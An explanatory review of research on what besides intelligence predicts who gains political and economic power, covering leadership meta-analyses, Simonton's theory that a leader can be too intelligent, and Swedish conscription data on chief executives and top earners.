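# Non-cognitive determinants of who gains political and economic power

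## What counts as a non-cognitive determinant of power?

Non-cognitive determinants of power are the things that affect who gains high office or a great fortune, apart from the reasoning ability that intelligence tests measure. Some are personal traits, such as ambition, ruthlessness or a commanding face. Others are circumstances, such as a rich family, loyal supporters or luck. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study them because test scores only partly predict who gains power. As far as anyone can tell, most heads of state and billionaires are not among the cleverest people alive.

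The careers of the highest scorers are fairly well known. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* reports on 259 people whom Duke University's Talent Identification Program identified as young adolescents with IQs of 160 or more, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. At age 40, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% had academic tenure, 9% held patents, and many were senior leaders in major organisations. *Who Rises to the Top?* covers 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By 38, they had reached leading positions in business, health care, law, universities and technology. These are remarkable careers, but they are mostly those of professionals rather than rulers. Groups this small would be unlikely to include a head of state anyway. There are roughly 200 heads of state among eight billion people, so even if an IQ of 160 made someone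 a thousand times as likely to become one, the chance of finding one in a group of 259 would be less than 1%.

AI researchers argue about how closely intelligence is linked to power because the answer affects whether a machine far smarter than any person would gain power because of its intelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the link is close, since he thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to collaborate. One reply is that intelligence can contribute strongly to power without being its only source.

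### Power, status and wealth

Social psychologists usually define power in terms of resources. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) defines it as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. Control is asymmetric when one side depends more on the other than vice versa. The resource has to matter to someone, so a manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want a place. It can also be something people want to avoid, such as a punishment. Power shrinks when the weaker side can get the same thing from someone else.

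Status is the respect or admiration that a person receives from others, so an accomplishment that nobody notices adds nothing to it. Power and status reinforce each other, since people entrust budgets and offices to those they respect, and controlling a budget may win respect. But a person can have much of one and little of the other, as with a feared official who has little status or a revered poet who has little power.

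Wealth is what a person owns minus what they owe, while income is what they receive over a year. Wealth is control over one kind of resource, and it gives its owner power over people who want money and cannot easily get it elsewhere. How much political power it brings varies. Magee and Galinsky describe a financial company that depends on a government institution for its legitimacy but gradually gains power over the government through lobbying and campaign contributions.

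They deliberately leave influence out of the definition, because if power is the capacity to influence people, then "the powerful have influence" is true by definition. Some definitions of intelligence have the same problem. Dwarkesh once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone pointed out that by this standard the most intelligent people in the world would be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. We can test whether intelligence brings power only if we measure the two separately, which is a good reason to define intelligence by test scores, even though they are narrow.

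In *Redefining power in social psychology*, Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025) treat resource control as only one dimension of power, the visible one. They add hidden power, which determines which issues come up for decision, and invisible power, which shapes what people regard as natural or inevitable. Their objection to defining power as resource control alone seems fair. Research on who rises tends to count offices, salaries and fortunes because they are easy to count, so it may miss an adviser who sets the agenda without holding office.

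### Seeking, selection and keeping

A person can end up without power at any of three stages: seeking a position, being selected for it, and keeping it. A trait that helps at one stage may have no effect at another, or may do harm.

The choice not to seek power may explain a good part of the puzzle about very intelligent people. According to *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, even profoundly gifted people primarily do what they are best at, and whether their strengths are mathematical or verbal predicts the direction they take. For many of them, that direction is research or a profession. A career at the top of a large organisation also takes up most of a person's life, and many able people choose not to pursue one.

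At the selection stage, voters, a board, a party or a circle of generals decide who gains power, and what they look for varies by setting. Magee and Galinsky cite work by Anderson, Spataro and Flynn in which conscientiousness predicted rank better than extraversion did in an engineering firm, and the reverse was true in a consulting firm. These judgments can also be very quick. Within minutes, members of a new group begin to differ in how much they take part, and those differences can produce a lasting ranking.

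Keeping power is in some ways easier than getting it. Magee and Galinsky mainly argue that hierarchies reinforce themselves, because holding power changes how people think and act in ways that help them keep and increase it, and because others expect more of people who already have status and give them better opportunities. Abuse of power has the opposite effect, because the holder loses respect and trust. When researchers study people who already hold power, this self-reinforcement makes it hard to tell whether a trait such as a president's self-assurance helped them win office or came from holding it.

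### Ability, personality and how to measure them

Cognitive ability, which intelligence tests measure, is the ability to reason and to solve verbal, numerical and spatial problems. A typical example is the General Aptitude Test Battery, whose general score combines tests of vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019, *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*).

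IQ is one scale for cognitive ability, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, of 15. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the mean and about 16% lie more than one SD above it. About 84% of people therefore have an IQ below 115, and about 98% have an IQ below 130. Statisticians write z for the number of SDs a person is above the mean.

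A correlation, r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. A correlation of 1 means that whoever scores higher on one measure always scores higher on the other, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Jay Zagorsky tracked 7,403 Americans across 25 years and found a correlation of 0.30 between their intelligence scores and their later income, according to a figure in a Macmillan textbook. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Here it is 9%, so many people with high intelligence scores could still have low incomes.

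Correlations come out too low when the people in a study vary less than the population does. This is called range restriction. Height matters a lot in basketball, but among professional players, nearly all of whom are very tall, it would be a much weaker predictor of who plays best. Salgado and Moscoso distinguish direct restriction, where people were selected on the test itself, from indirect restriction, where they were selected on something else that correlates with the test. Leaders are an example of indirect restriction, since a degree or a professional career has often filtered them for ability long before they take a test.

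Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction requires the spread in the right comparison population, which researchers often have to guess. If they assume that the spread in the sample is half that in the population, the correction doubles the correlation, as *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out. Researchers still disagree about how much to correct. For admissions tests, *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* describes one camp that would raise correlations by up to 30% and another that would raise them by 30% to over 70%.

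The standard scheme for describing personality is the Big Five. Extraversion is sociability and energy; conscientiousness is self-discipline and care; openness is curiosity and imagination; agreeableness is warmth and trust towards others; neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety and unstable moods. Researchers nearly always measure these traits by asking people about themselves. In an example from *Noncognitive Skills as Human Capital* (Lundberg 2018), someone who agrees with the statement "I sympathize with others' feelings" scores higher on agreeableness. Many large household surveys use only fifteen such items, so they measure personality less precisely than an intelligence test measures intelligence.

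### Traits, circumstances and a loose label

Someone who moved to another country or took another surname would keep personal traits such as conscientiousness, height and a taste for risk, but would lose circumstances such as a father on the throne, an army that obeys or a rival who dies at the right moment. The engineer Richard Trevithick, whom Dwarkesh mentions, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty despite his technical ability.

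Non-cognitive traits are not sharply separate from family background. Lundberg reports twin-study estimates that genes account for 40 to 60% of the variation in personality. Early experience shapes much of the rest, so a family that leaves a child money has usually also influenced the child's character. Lundberg also notes growing evidence that traits that help in one social or economic setting may hurt in another.

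"Non-cognitive" is a poor word. Economists popularized it as a label for whatever test scores leave out, sensibly arguing that "personality, persistence, motivation, and charm matter for success in life" (Heckman, Stixrud and Urzua). Psychologists tend to dislike the word because persisting at a task or dealing well with other people takes thought, and Lundberg grants that this thought is not clearly distinct from what a pattern-completion test demands. D'Eon (2015), in *Non-cognitive does not work; we need a new name*, makes the same complaint on behalf of medical educators, who see complex communication and even empathy as learned skills that require deep thinking. Lundberg keeps the word anyway because it is familiar and there is no clearly better one.

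"Non-cognitive" can therefore only mean "not captured by the test score". A politician who charms a hostile room is reading faces, guessing motives and choosing words. These skills all take thought, and they count as non-cognitive only because IQ tests don't measure them. A finding that charm matters more than IQ would not show that thinking matters little.

### How clever should one expect the powerful to be?

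Suppose that power and intelligence correlate at r and that both follow a normal distribution. Then there is a simple rule for the average intelligence of people at a given level of power:

expected intelligence (in SDs) = r × power (in SDs)

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) reports a corrected correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. Suppose intelligence and power are correlated to the same degree. A person at the one-in-a-thousand level of power is 3.09 SDs above the mean in power, so their expected intelligence is 0.27 × 3.09 = 0.83 SDs above the mean, an IQ of about 113. At the one-in-a-million level, 4.75 SDs above the mean, the expected IQ is about 119, which many schoolteachers exceed.

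These are averages, and individual scores vary around them almost as much as in the whole population (an SD of a little over 14 points instead of 15). Of the people at the one-in-a-million level of power, about one in eleven would have an IQ below 100, and about one in seven would be in the top 1% for intelligence. By the same rule, someone with an IQ of 160 (4 SDs above the mean) would on average be only 1.08 SDs above the mean in power, a level that about one person in seven exceeds.

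The results change a good deal when the same calculation is done with other values of r. The lowest r in the table, 0.21, is what Judge and colleagues found before correcting for range restriction.

| Correlation r | Expected IQ, one in a thousand for power | Expected IQ, one in a million for power | Share of the one-in-a-million group in the top 1% for IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 110 | 115 | 9% |
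| 0.27 | 113 | 119 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 123 | 136 | 52% |

If intelligence helps, this divergence at the extremes needs an explanation. In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2015) thinks that trade-offs, such as the problems a very high IQ might bring, are common but cannot be the general explanation, because the same divergence appears nearly everywhere. For example, the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players, and the tallest people are not the heaviest.

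Lewis's own explanation is group size. Suppose wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness, and that 10 people are at +4 SD in intelligence and about 500 are at +3. The 10 are richer on average, because their combined scores average 4 rather than 3. But the most conscientious of 10 people will typically be about 1.5 SDs above the mean, and the most conscientious of 500 about 3, so the highest combined score is around 5.5 in the small group and 6 in the large one. The richest person therefore probably comes from the less intelligent group, even though intelligence always helps in this example and correlates with wealth at 0.71, far above anything in the real data. Adding more traits and luck widens the gap.

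The rule rests on assumptions that may fail at the very top. Fortunes are far from normally distributed, and Lewis concedes that measuring them in SDs may mislead. Ranks give a similar picture, though. If Bill Gates is about 4 SDs above average in intelligence, he was only among the smartest tens of thousands of Americans when he was the richest. The correlation for leadership in general also may not hold for presidents and billionaires, and some evidence suggests that intelligence and power are more closely linked at that level. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* reports that about 50% of a large set of American leaders had attended a university or graduate school with average test scores in the top 1%, about fifty times the expected share. Taken at face value, that would require a correlation near 0.5 for people at the one-in-a-million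 level. But the scores are school averages, not the leaders' own, and a famous university also provides friends, credentials and prestige, which are non-cognitive advantages.

Even if the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.5, the expected IQ of someone with one-in-a-million power is 136, a score that about one person in 120 reaches or exceeds. Intelligence can therefore affect who gains power even if the people at the top are far from the most intelligent, so a list of unimpressive rulers is not evidence that intelligence has no effect.

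## How well do intelligence and personality predict who becomes a leader?

The correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership comes from a meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, which pooled 151 samples from earlier studies that had measured both. The average correlation was 0.21 after correcting for measurement error, and 0.27 after also correcting for range restriction. Psychologists had expected a stronger correlation. In 1986, a much smaller meta-analysis by Lord, De Vader and Alliger had found one of about 0.5.

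The correction for range restriction assumes that each extra IQ point makes the same difference to a leader's rating as to anyone else's, and that everything else that affects the rating varies as much among leaders as among other people. In its simplest form, for people selected on the test itself, it is

corrected r = u × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where r is the correlation in the sample and u is the population's SD divided by the sample's SD. Getting from 0.21 to 0.27 takes a u of about 1.3, which means that the leaders' IQs have an SD of about 11.5 points instead of 15.

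That may be a little too high. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) reports the scores of 171 middle managers on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test. Their SD was 6.2 points, against a recommended population figure of 7.3, so the ratio of the two (u) was about 1.17. Correcting for that would raise 0.21 to only 0.24. Other kinds of leader may vary less in intelligence than these managers did, but a figure between 0.2 and 0.3 seems reasonable for leaders in general.

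Judge, Colbert and Ilies also found that leadership correlated more strongly with intelligence as judged by other people than with intelligence test scores. Colleagues may notice good judgement that a test misses. But people also tend to assume that leaders are clever, which would raise the correlation even if intelligence had no effect on who leads, so the test results are more reliable. Antonakis and colleagues quote a correlation of 0.17 from the same meta-analysis between tested intelligence and other people's ratings of the leader, which means test scores account for about 3% of the variation in those ratings.

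Recent research has also lowered estimates of how well intelligence predicts performance in jobs generally. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024) point out that the best-known data are more than 50 years old. In studies from this century, they found a corrected correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and job performance, less than half the 0.51 that psychologists had long quoted. The correlation between intelligence and leadership therefore no longer looks unusually low.

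### Personality

Personality predicts who becomes a leader at least as well as intelligence does. *Personality and leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002) pooled 222 correlations from 73 samples and separated leadership emergence (being chosen or recognised as a leader) from leadership effectiveness (doing well once in the role).

| Trait | Leadership overall | Emergence | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
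| Extraversion | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | -0.24 | -0.24 | -0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The correlation for intelligence that is most comparable with the personality figures is probably 0.21, since those figures are not corrected for range restriction. None of these correlations is large. If extraversion and leadership correlate at 0.31 and both follow a normal distribution, someone more extraverted than 84% of people has a 63% chance of being above average in leadership. For someone equally high in agreeableness, the chance is 53%. The five personality traits together have a combined correlation of 0.48 with leadership, which means they account for about 23% of the variation in it.

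The emergence column matters more for the question of who gains power. Comparing it with the effectiveness column suggests that groups don't quite choose the people who will lead them best. Agreeableness barely predicts who is chosen, but it predicts how well people lead about as strongly as the other traits do. Conscientiousness predicts being chosen twice as strongly as it predicts leading well.

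An experiment by Härtel, Hoch and Back (2024), in *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups*, suggests how this happens. They put 364 people, most of them students in Germany, into online groups whose members took turns leading short tasks. Six trained raters coded each leader's behavior from video recordings, and the members rated one another. Extraverts concentrated on the task, which made them seem assertive, and members weighed assertiveness heavily when deciding who was leaderlike. Agreeable people paid more attention to the other members and seemed trustworthy, and emotionally stable people seemed calm. Members gave more weight to trustworthiness and calm when they judged how well someone had led. The members were strangers who met briefly by video, so the study is better evidence about first impressions than about careers.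 Extraversion may also explain why narcissists tend to emerge as leaders, according to the meta-analysis *Narcissism and leadership*.

The 2002 figures are still a sound starting point, but the correlations vary a good deal between settings. They were stronger among students than in business, or in government and the military, where most power lies. *Personality and Leadership* (Javalagi, Newman and Li, 2024) has since extended the analysis to 120 samples on emergence and 116 on effectiveness, with more than 30,000 people in each set. It found that the Big Five, particularly extraversion and agreeableness, predict effectiveness better in collectivist societies, where people value their dependence on the group. It also found that honesty-humility, a trait covering sincerity, fairness and modesty, predicts effectiveness even after accounting for the Big Five, though honest people may still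 find it harder to be chosen as leaders.

Each of these meta-analyses looked at only one kind of trait. Extraversion and openness both correlate with intelligence to some degree, so part of the apparent effect of personality could be an effect of ability, or the reverse. *Being Smart Is Not Enough* (2020) measured both in the same leaders. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.14 with how high a person had risen, 0.22 with income and 0.24 with the supervisor's rating of their performance. The sample was small enough that the 0.14 could be chance. Adding the Big Five explained a further 8% of the variation in level, 9% in income and 15% in rated performance, so the effect of personality was not just an effect of ability. With the other traits held constant, the less emotionally stable leaders had risen higher, which is the opposite of what the meta-analysis of personality would predict.

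Leaders' behaviour predicts their ratings better than their traits do. *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership* (DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2011) combined gender, intelligence and the Big Five with behaviours such as setting clear tasks, showing concern for subordinates and inspiring them. Traits and behaviours together explained at least 31% of the variation in each of four outcomes: the leader's rated effectiveness, the group's performance, and followers' satisfaction with the leader and with their jobs. The behaviours tended to explain more than the traits did. Earlier meta-analyses had found the same gap, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.44 for considerate and inspiring behaviour and 0.16 to 0.24 for personality. Some of this gap is probably an artefact. In many such studies the same subordinates describe the boss's behaviour and rate the boss's effectiveness, and those who like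 the boss will give high marks for both.

### Wanting to lead

Clever, extraverted people who don't want to lead usually don't become leaders. Chan and Drasgow (2001), in *Toward a Theory of Individual Differences and Leadership*, treated this desire as a separate characteristic called motivation to lead. Their questionnaire measures whether people enjoy leading and think of themselves as leaders, whether they feel a duty to lead when asked, and how far they weigh the personal costs before agreeing. The answers helped to predict behavioural measures of leadership potential even after accounting for cognitive ability, personality and values. Badura and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation to Lead*, pooled the later research and argued that personality affects who leads partly through this motivation, so that extraverts, for example, lead more often partly because they more often want to.

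People who have led well before will tend to say that they like leading, so the motivation could be a result of success. Studies that follow people for a long time make it easier to tell whether motivation leads to success or results from it. *On the Value of Aiming High* (Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller, 2012) used records on 717 people whom the psychologist Lewis Terman had picked as children for their very high IQs. He and his successors followed them for seven decades, starting in the 1920s. The more ambitious among them got more education, more prestigious occupations and higher incomes. People tended to be more ambitious if they were conscientious, extraverted, emotionally stable or especially able, or if their parents had prestigious occupations.

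Everyone in Terman's group was highly intelligent, so this is fairly good evidence that ambition helps determine what very intelligent people do with their ability. It does not show that they could have gained great power if they had wanted it, because a prestigious occupation may well be a professorship, and few members of the group would have run for office.

*The Personalities of Politicians* (Hanania, 2017) surveyed 278 American state legislators, who described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable, emotionally stable and conscientious than other Americans do. Most of these differences are expected, but the agreeableness is surprising because that trait seems to do little to help people emerge as leaders. Perhaps voters care about it more than work groups do, but politicians also present themselves as likeable as part of their job, and may do the same on a questionnaire. A survey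 of winners also cannot separate the traits that make people stand for office from the traits that make voters choose them. To do that, researchers would need to survey losing candidates and people who considered standing but decided against it.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

All the correlations so far measure a straight-line relationship, in which ten more IQ points help a leader as much at 130 as at 100. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that the relationship should be curved, and that beyond some point more intelligence should hurt. Antonakis and colleagues, including Simonton, set out the theory as a series of models, each adding an assumption.

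If people simply accepted the lead of anyone more intelligent than they were, a would-be leader's influence would be the share of the group who were less intelligent. If intelligence in the group is normally distributed, that share is 50% for someone at the mean, 84% for someone one SD above it and 98% for someone two SDs above it. More intelligence would therefore always increase influence, but above the mean each additional SD would add less.

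Simonton then supposed that people cannot follow someone whose reasoning is too far beyond their own, and set the limit at about one SD. The leader now reaches only the members between z − 1 and z. This band is largest, at 38% of the group, when the leader is half an SD above the mean. Simonton assumed that a very clever leader could not reach more people by simplifying the message, because less intelligent members might find it condescending and more intelligent ones might find it unsophisticated. This is perhaps the weakest assumption in the theory, since good politicians and teachers simplify all the time.

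The next assumption concerns rivals. Members who are more intelligent than the leader can see the flaws in the leader's proposals and offer better ones, so Simonton subtracted them:

influence = (share of the group between z − 1 and z) − (share above z)

For a normal distribution, this is highest at z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19, which gives the theory's figure of 1.2 SDs. There, 31% of the group scores below the leader but can still follow what they say, and 12% scores higher than the leader. Someone three SDs above the mean has almost no rivals, but only about 2% of the group can follow what they say.

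The position of the peak hardly depends on the limit of one SD, which looks arbitrary. If people could understand a leader two SDs above them, the peak would only move from 1.19 to 1.35. What the group wants matters much more. If it mainly wants encouragement and good relations, rivals matter less and the peak falls towards half an SD. The peak rises or disappears if the group only wants its problems solved, because being understood then matters less.

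Finally, Simonton noted that groups differ in average intelligence. Members of a parliament are on average more intelligent than members of a street gang, so the ideal leader of a parliament is more intelligent too. The theory does not resolve the conflict this creates in a democracy, where a party leader has to win over colleagues first and then voters, because the two groups have different averages and therefore different ideal leaders.

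Antonakis and colleagues carried out the first direct test. They studied 379 managers, nearly all from seven multinational companies and the rest from an executive course, who were rated by 2,905 of their subordinates, peers and superiors. The companies' personnel offices chose the raters, so that managers could not pick their friends. The raters described how much each manager did things such as setting a strategy, helping people with their work and inspiring them. The researchers assumed that the subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so the theory predicted that ratings would be highest for managers with an IQ of 124, 18 points above that average.

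Ratings rose steeply with intelligence at first, then peaked at an IQ of around 120. The curve was statistically significant for eight of the ten kinds of good leadership in the study. Raters' satisfaction with the manager and their view of the manager's effectiveness peaked at almost the same IQ. The difference from the predicted peak of 124 was within sampling error. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that these managers' jobs leaned somewhat towards personal relations, which would lower the peak. A simpler explanation may be that people in the same kind of job vary less in IQ than the population does. If the SD among the subordinates was 12 points and the limit of comprehension was still 15 points, Simonton's formula gives a peak of about 120.

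The evidence that managers' ratings rise with intelligence is stronger than the evidence that they fall among the most intelligent managers. Only 171 of the 379 managers took the intelligence test, and their average IQ was about 111. If their scores were normally distributed, roughly 40 of them were above 120 and only about 10 above 130. Antonakis and colleagues also fitted a parabola, which is symmetrical, so it could show a peak and a decline even if ratings rose and then levelled off. The result held without one possible outlier, and intelligence helped to predict the ratings of managers left out of the calculation, but neither check establishes whether ratings fall at the top of the range.

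The study also measured leadership by colleagues' ratings, and a very intelligent manager might get poor ratings but good results. The participants were middle managers, whom their companies had already selected in various ways. Antonakis and colleagues expect the peak to be much higher among chief executives, whose work involves more problem-solving, and think there may be no peak at all.

Far larger samples show no sign that high intelligence does harm. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four studies that had followed representative groups of Americans and Britons from youth, 48,558 people in all. Higher ability in youth went with better results later on most measures of education, work, health and social life. They also tested whether these relationships curved, including the popular idea that extra intelligence stops mattering above an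 IQ of 100 or 120. Allowing for a curve explained on average only another 0.1% of the variation in an outcome, compared with about 3% in the study of managers. They found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping.

In a representative sample of that size, about 1,100 people would have IQs above 130, so Brown, Wai and Chabris were in a much better position to see a decline if there was one. Their results make it hard to believe that high intelligence damages people's lives or careers in general. But they do not quite refute Simonton's theory, which is about how a group sees its leader. A very intelligent person can earn well as a surgeon or an engineer without needing to be understood by many less intelligent people. A penalty that applied only to winning followers would matter a great deal in elections but barely show up in figures on income and health.

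### American presidents

The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand." There is a little evidence that high intelligence can reduce a leader's popular support. In Simonton's research on American presidents, which Antonakis and colleagues summarise, the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory.

More intelligent presidents seem to perform better in office. In data that Simonton published in 2002, presidents' estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. The relation was about as strong when Antonakis and colleagues reanalysed the data, allowing for measurement error and for wars, scandals, assassination and a president's record as a war hero. This is two or three times the usual figure for leaders, but with only 41 presidents in the data, the true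 correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. It also isn't direct evidence about who becomes president. Antonakis and colleagues go too far when they infer from it that intelligence does not decide who is elected. They argue that selection on intelligence would have left the presidents too similar for a strong correlation to appear, but selection weakens a correlation without removing it, and a group can be far above average and still vary a good deal.

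These studies rely on estimates of presidents' intelligence, because no president took an intelligence test for them. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, produced IQ scores for all 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. Eight already had scores from Catharine Cox, a psychologist who in 1926 estimated the IQs of historical figures from records of what they did when young. Simonton also had ratings of "intellectual brilliance" for 39 presidents, based on descriptions of their personalities in biographies, and experts' ratings of openness for 32. He used the statistical relations between the three measures to fill in the missing IQs. More than 30 of the scores are therefore inferred from descriptions of personality, on a scale set by Cox's estimates for the other eight. The estimates for George W. Bush ranged from about 111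 to about 139 depending on the method, or from somewhat above average to the top 1% of the population.

The ranking of the presidents is probably more reliable than the scores. Few historians would dispute that Thomas Jefferson was more of an intellectual than Warren Harding. But the ranking can also be biased, because biographers know how each presidency turned out and may describe a successful president as shrewd and far-sighted and a failed one as dull. Simonton removed the names and other identifying details before his raters read the descriptions. This kept a president's reputation from swaying the raters, but it didn't remove any bias already in the biographers' descriptions. Part of the 0.55 therefore probably reflects historians' agreement about who was a good president.

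## How intelligent are top earners, chief executives and elected politicians?

Researchers can study how intelligent Sweden's leading men are because nearly all of them took the same intelligence test at about 18. Sweden, Norway and Finland long required men to do military service, and their armed forces tested recruits to decide how best to use them. The Swedish register covers about two million people, including about 90% of men for the test years 1969 to 2006, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Review paper about the Swedish Military Conscription Register* (2022). Researchers can link the scores to each man's later income, job and company.

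These records avoid two problems with the studies in the last section. Range restriction hardly arises because the men who never rose took the test too, and success cannot have affected the men's scores because they took the test before their careers began. The Swedish test covers logic, vocabulary, spatial reasoning and technical understanding, and the military reports the result on a scale from 1 to 9, in steps of half an SD. *How intelligence and emotional control are related to suicidal behavior* reports that when 107 men retook the test one to three years later, their two results correlated at 0.81. That is good but leaves some noise in each man's score. The scale also has a low ceiling. Its top step covers about 4% of men, those with an IQ above roughly 126, so most of these studies cannot detect differences in intelligence among them.

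Psychologists also interviewed Swedish conscripts for about half an hour and gave them a second score from 1 to 9, which researchers call non-cognitive ability. The psychologists gave high marks to men who took responsibility, made friends easily, acted on their own initiative, finished what they started and stayed calm under stress. Wanting to do military service did not raise the score. The score is not purely non-cognitive, because the psychologist saw the man's intelligence test result before the interview, and the two scores correlate at about 0.34. It also combines traits that may have different effects. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, found that conscientious people tend to get more education and high-paying jobs, while extraverts get less education and more work experience.

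### Chief executives

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) used the scores of 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company with at least five employees at some time between 2004 and 2010. Most of these companies were small, and only 148 men ran one with assets above about $1.3 billion. The table shows how many SDs each group's average score was above the average for all the men.

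| Group | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, assets under $13 million | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Chief executives, $13 million to $130 million | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Chief executives, $130 million to $1.3 billion | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Chief executives, over $1.3 billion | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| Doctors | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Engineers | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Lawyers | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Finance professionals | 0.61 | 0.64 |

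The chief executives of large companies had an average IQ of about 116, slightly below that of doctors. The median chief executive was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability and the top 8% for non-cognitive ability, and one in twenty had scored below the average man on the intelligence test. Non-cognitive ability sets them apart from other professionals, and it was also the best predictor of who became a chief executive. When Adams and colleagues combined three traits into the score that best predicted who would become one, non-cognitive ability got a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% on this score.

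These results fit the modest correlation between intelligence and leadership that Judge and colleagues found. If the 148 men had been the most powerful 148 of the 1.3 million, their average score would imply a correlation of about 0.27 between intelligence and power. Some politicians and owners had more power than they did, but the similarity to Judge and colleagues' estimate suggests that the correlation does not become much stronger at the top of business. The Swedish scores also cast doubt on the higher estimates for American leaders that rely on the average test scores of the universities they attended. Jonathan Wai used that method to put 39% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies in the top 1% for ability, while in Sweden 17% of large-company chiefs were in the top 4%. However, American companies are bigger and may choose their chief executives differently.

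More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief. Some of them had become doctors or academics and perhaps never wanted to run a company. But among those whose occupation was on record, about 18,000 were managers in business, more than a hundred for every large-company chief. Of these managers, 3,610 already ran a smaller company. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many managers would turn down the top job, and suggest that relevant experience, connections and luck decide who gets it. The ratio slightly overstates their case. With only 148 jobs, far more men would qualify than could be hired unless the standard were extreme, and the scores have too low a ceiling to show who would meet an extreme standard. A board might be choosing the most persuasive manager in ten thousand, but the psychologist would give him a 9, the same score that one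 man in twenty-five gets.

The three traits do little to explain why chief executives earn so much. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the average man, and almost 10 times as much as men with the same traits. On the logarithmic scale that Adams and colleagues used, the traits account for a tenth of the premium. Among chief executives, the traits explain at most 9% of the variation in pay, while company size explains 39%. In this group, an extra standard deviation of cognitive ability goes with about 13% more pay, compared with 11% for non-cognitive ability.

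Adams and colleagues tested whether very high intelligence is a handicap for a chief executive, as Simonton's theory of leadership might suggest. Using detailed test results, they split the top 4% of scorers into four groups and found that pay kept rising with ability in roughly a straight line. This supports the view of Antonakis and colleagues that the ideal intelligence is higher for chief executives than for middle managers, or that there is no upper limit, though higher pay doesn't necessarily mean better leadership. Among the 1,683 men who had been chief executive of at least two companies, the traits explained at most about 3% of the differences in how they ran them, as measured by borrowing, acquisitions, profitability and the like.

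### Top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores of 59,387 Swedish men with their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Better-paid men were more intelligent on average, up to a wage of about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker.

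Keuschnigg and colleagues think the reason is family background and luck. A man from a well-connected family can get into the best-paid jobs more easily, and an early lucky break leads to further ones. As in Lewis's example, the luckiest members of the larger, moderately able group could then take many of the top places. Pay at the top can also rise without any rise in ability. Wages in Swedish finance rose sharply over several decades, but Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found no improvement in the talent of its workers, either on average or at the top.

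The economists Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found the opposite in Finland and Norway, where ability rose fastest among the highest earners, the group in which it had levelled off in Sweden. Their paper, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025, used data on more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored one SD higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half an SD higher than the bottom 1%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early note on the Finnish data, reports that men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile for cognitive ability. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings were on average at the 68th percentile for ability, and those in the top 1% were at the 80th.

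The simple rule from the first section predicts the top of the Finnish and Norwegian curves, including the steepening, without any special advantage for intelligence in the best-paid jobs. If ability and earnings follow normal distributions with a correlation of about 0.37, the top 1% of earners will on average be one SD more intelligent than median earners. The curve will also get steeper towards the top, because neighbouring percentiles are further apart in SDs at the extremes than in the middle. The rule also predicts a rise of about half an SD between the 90th percentile and the top 1%. There was no such rise in Sweden, so the Swedish result needs a special explanation.

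Chance could explain the small drop at the very top but not the missing half an SD. The Swedish top 1% was only about 590 men, but that is enough to estimate their average to within about a tenth of an SD.

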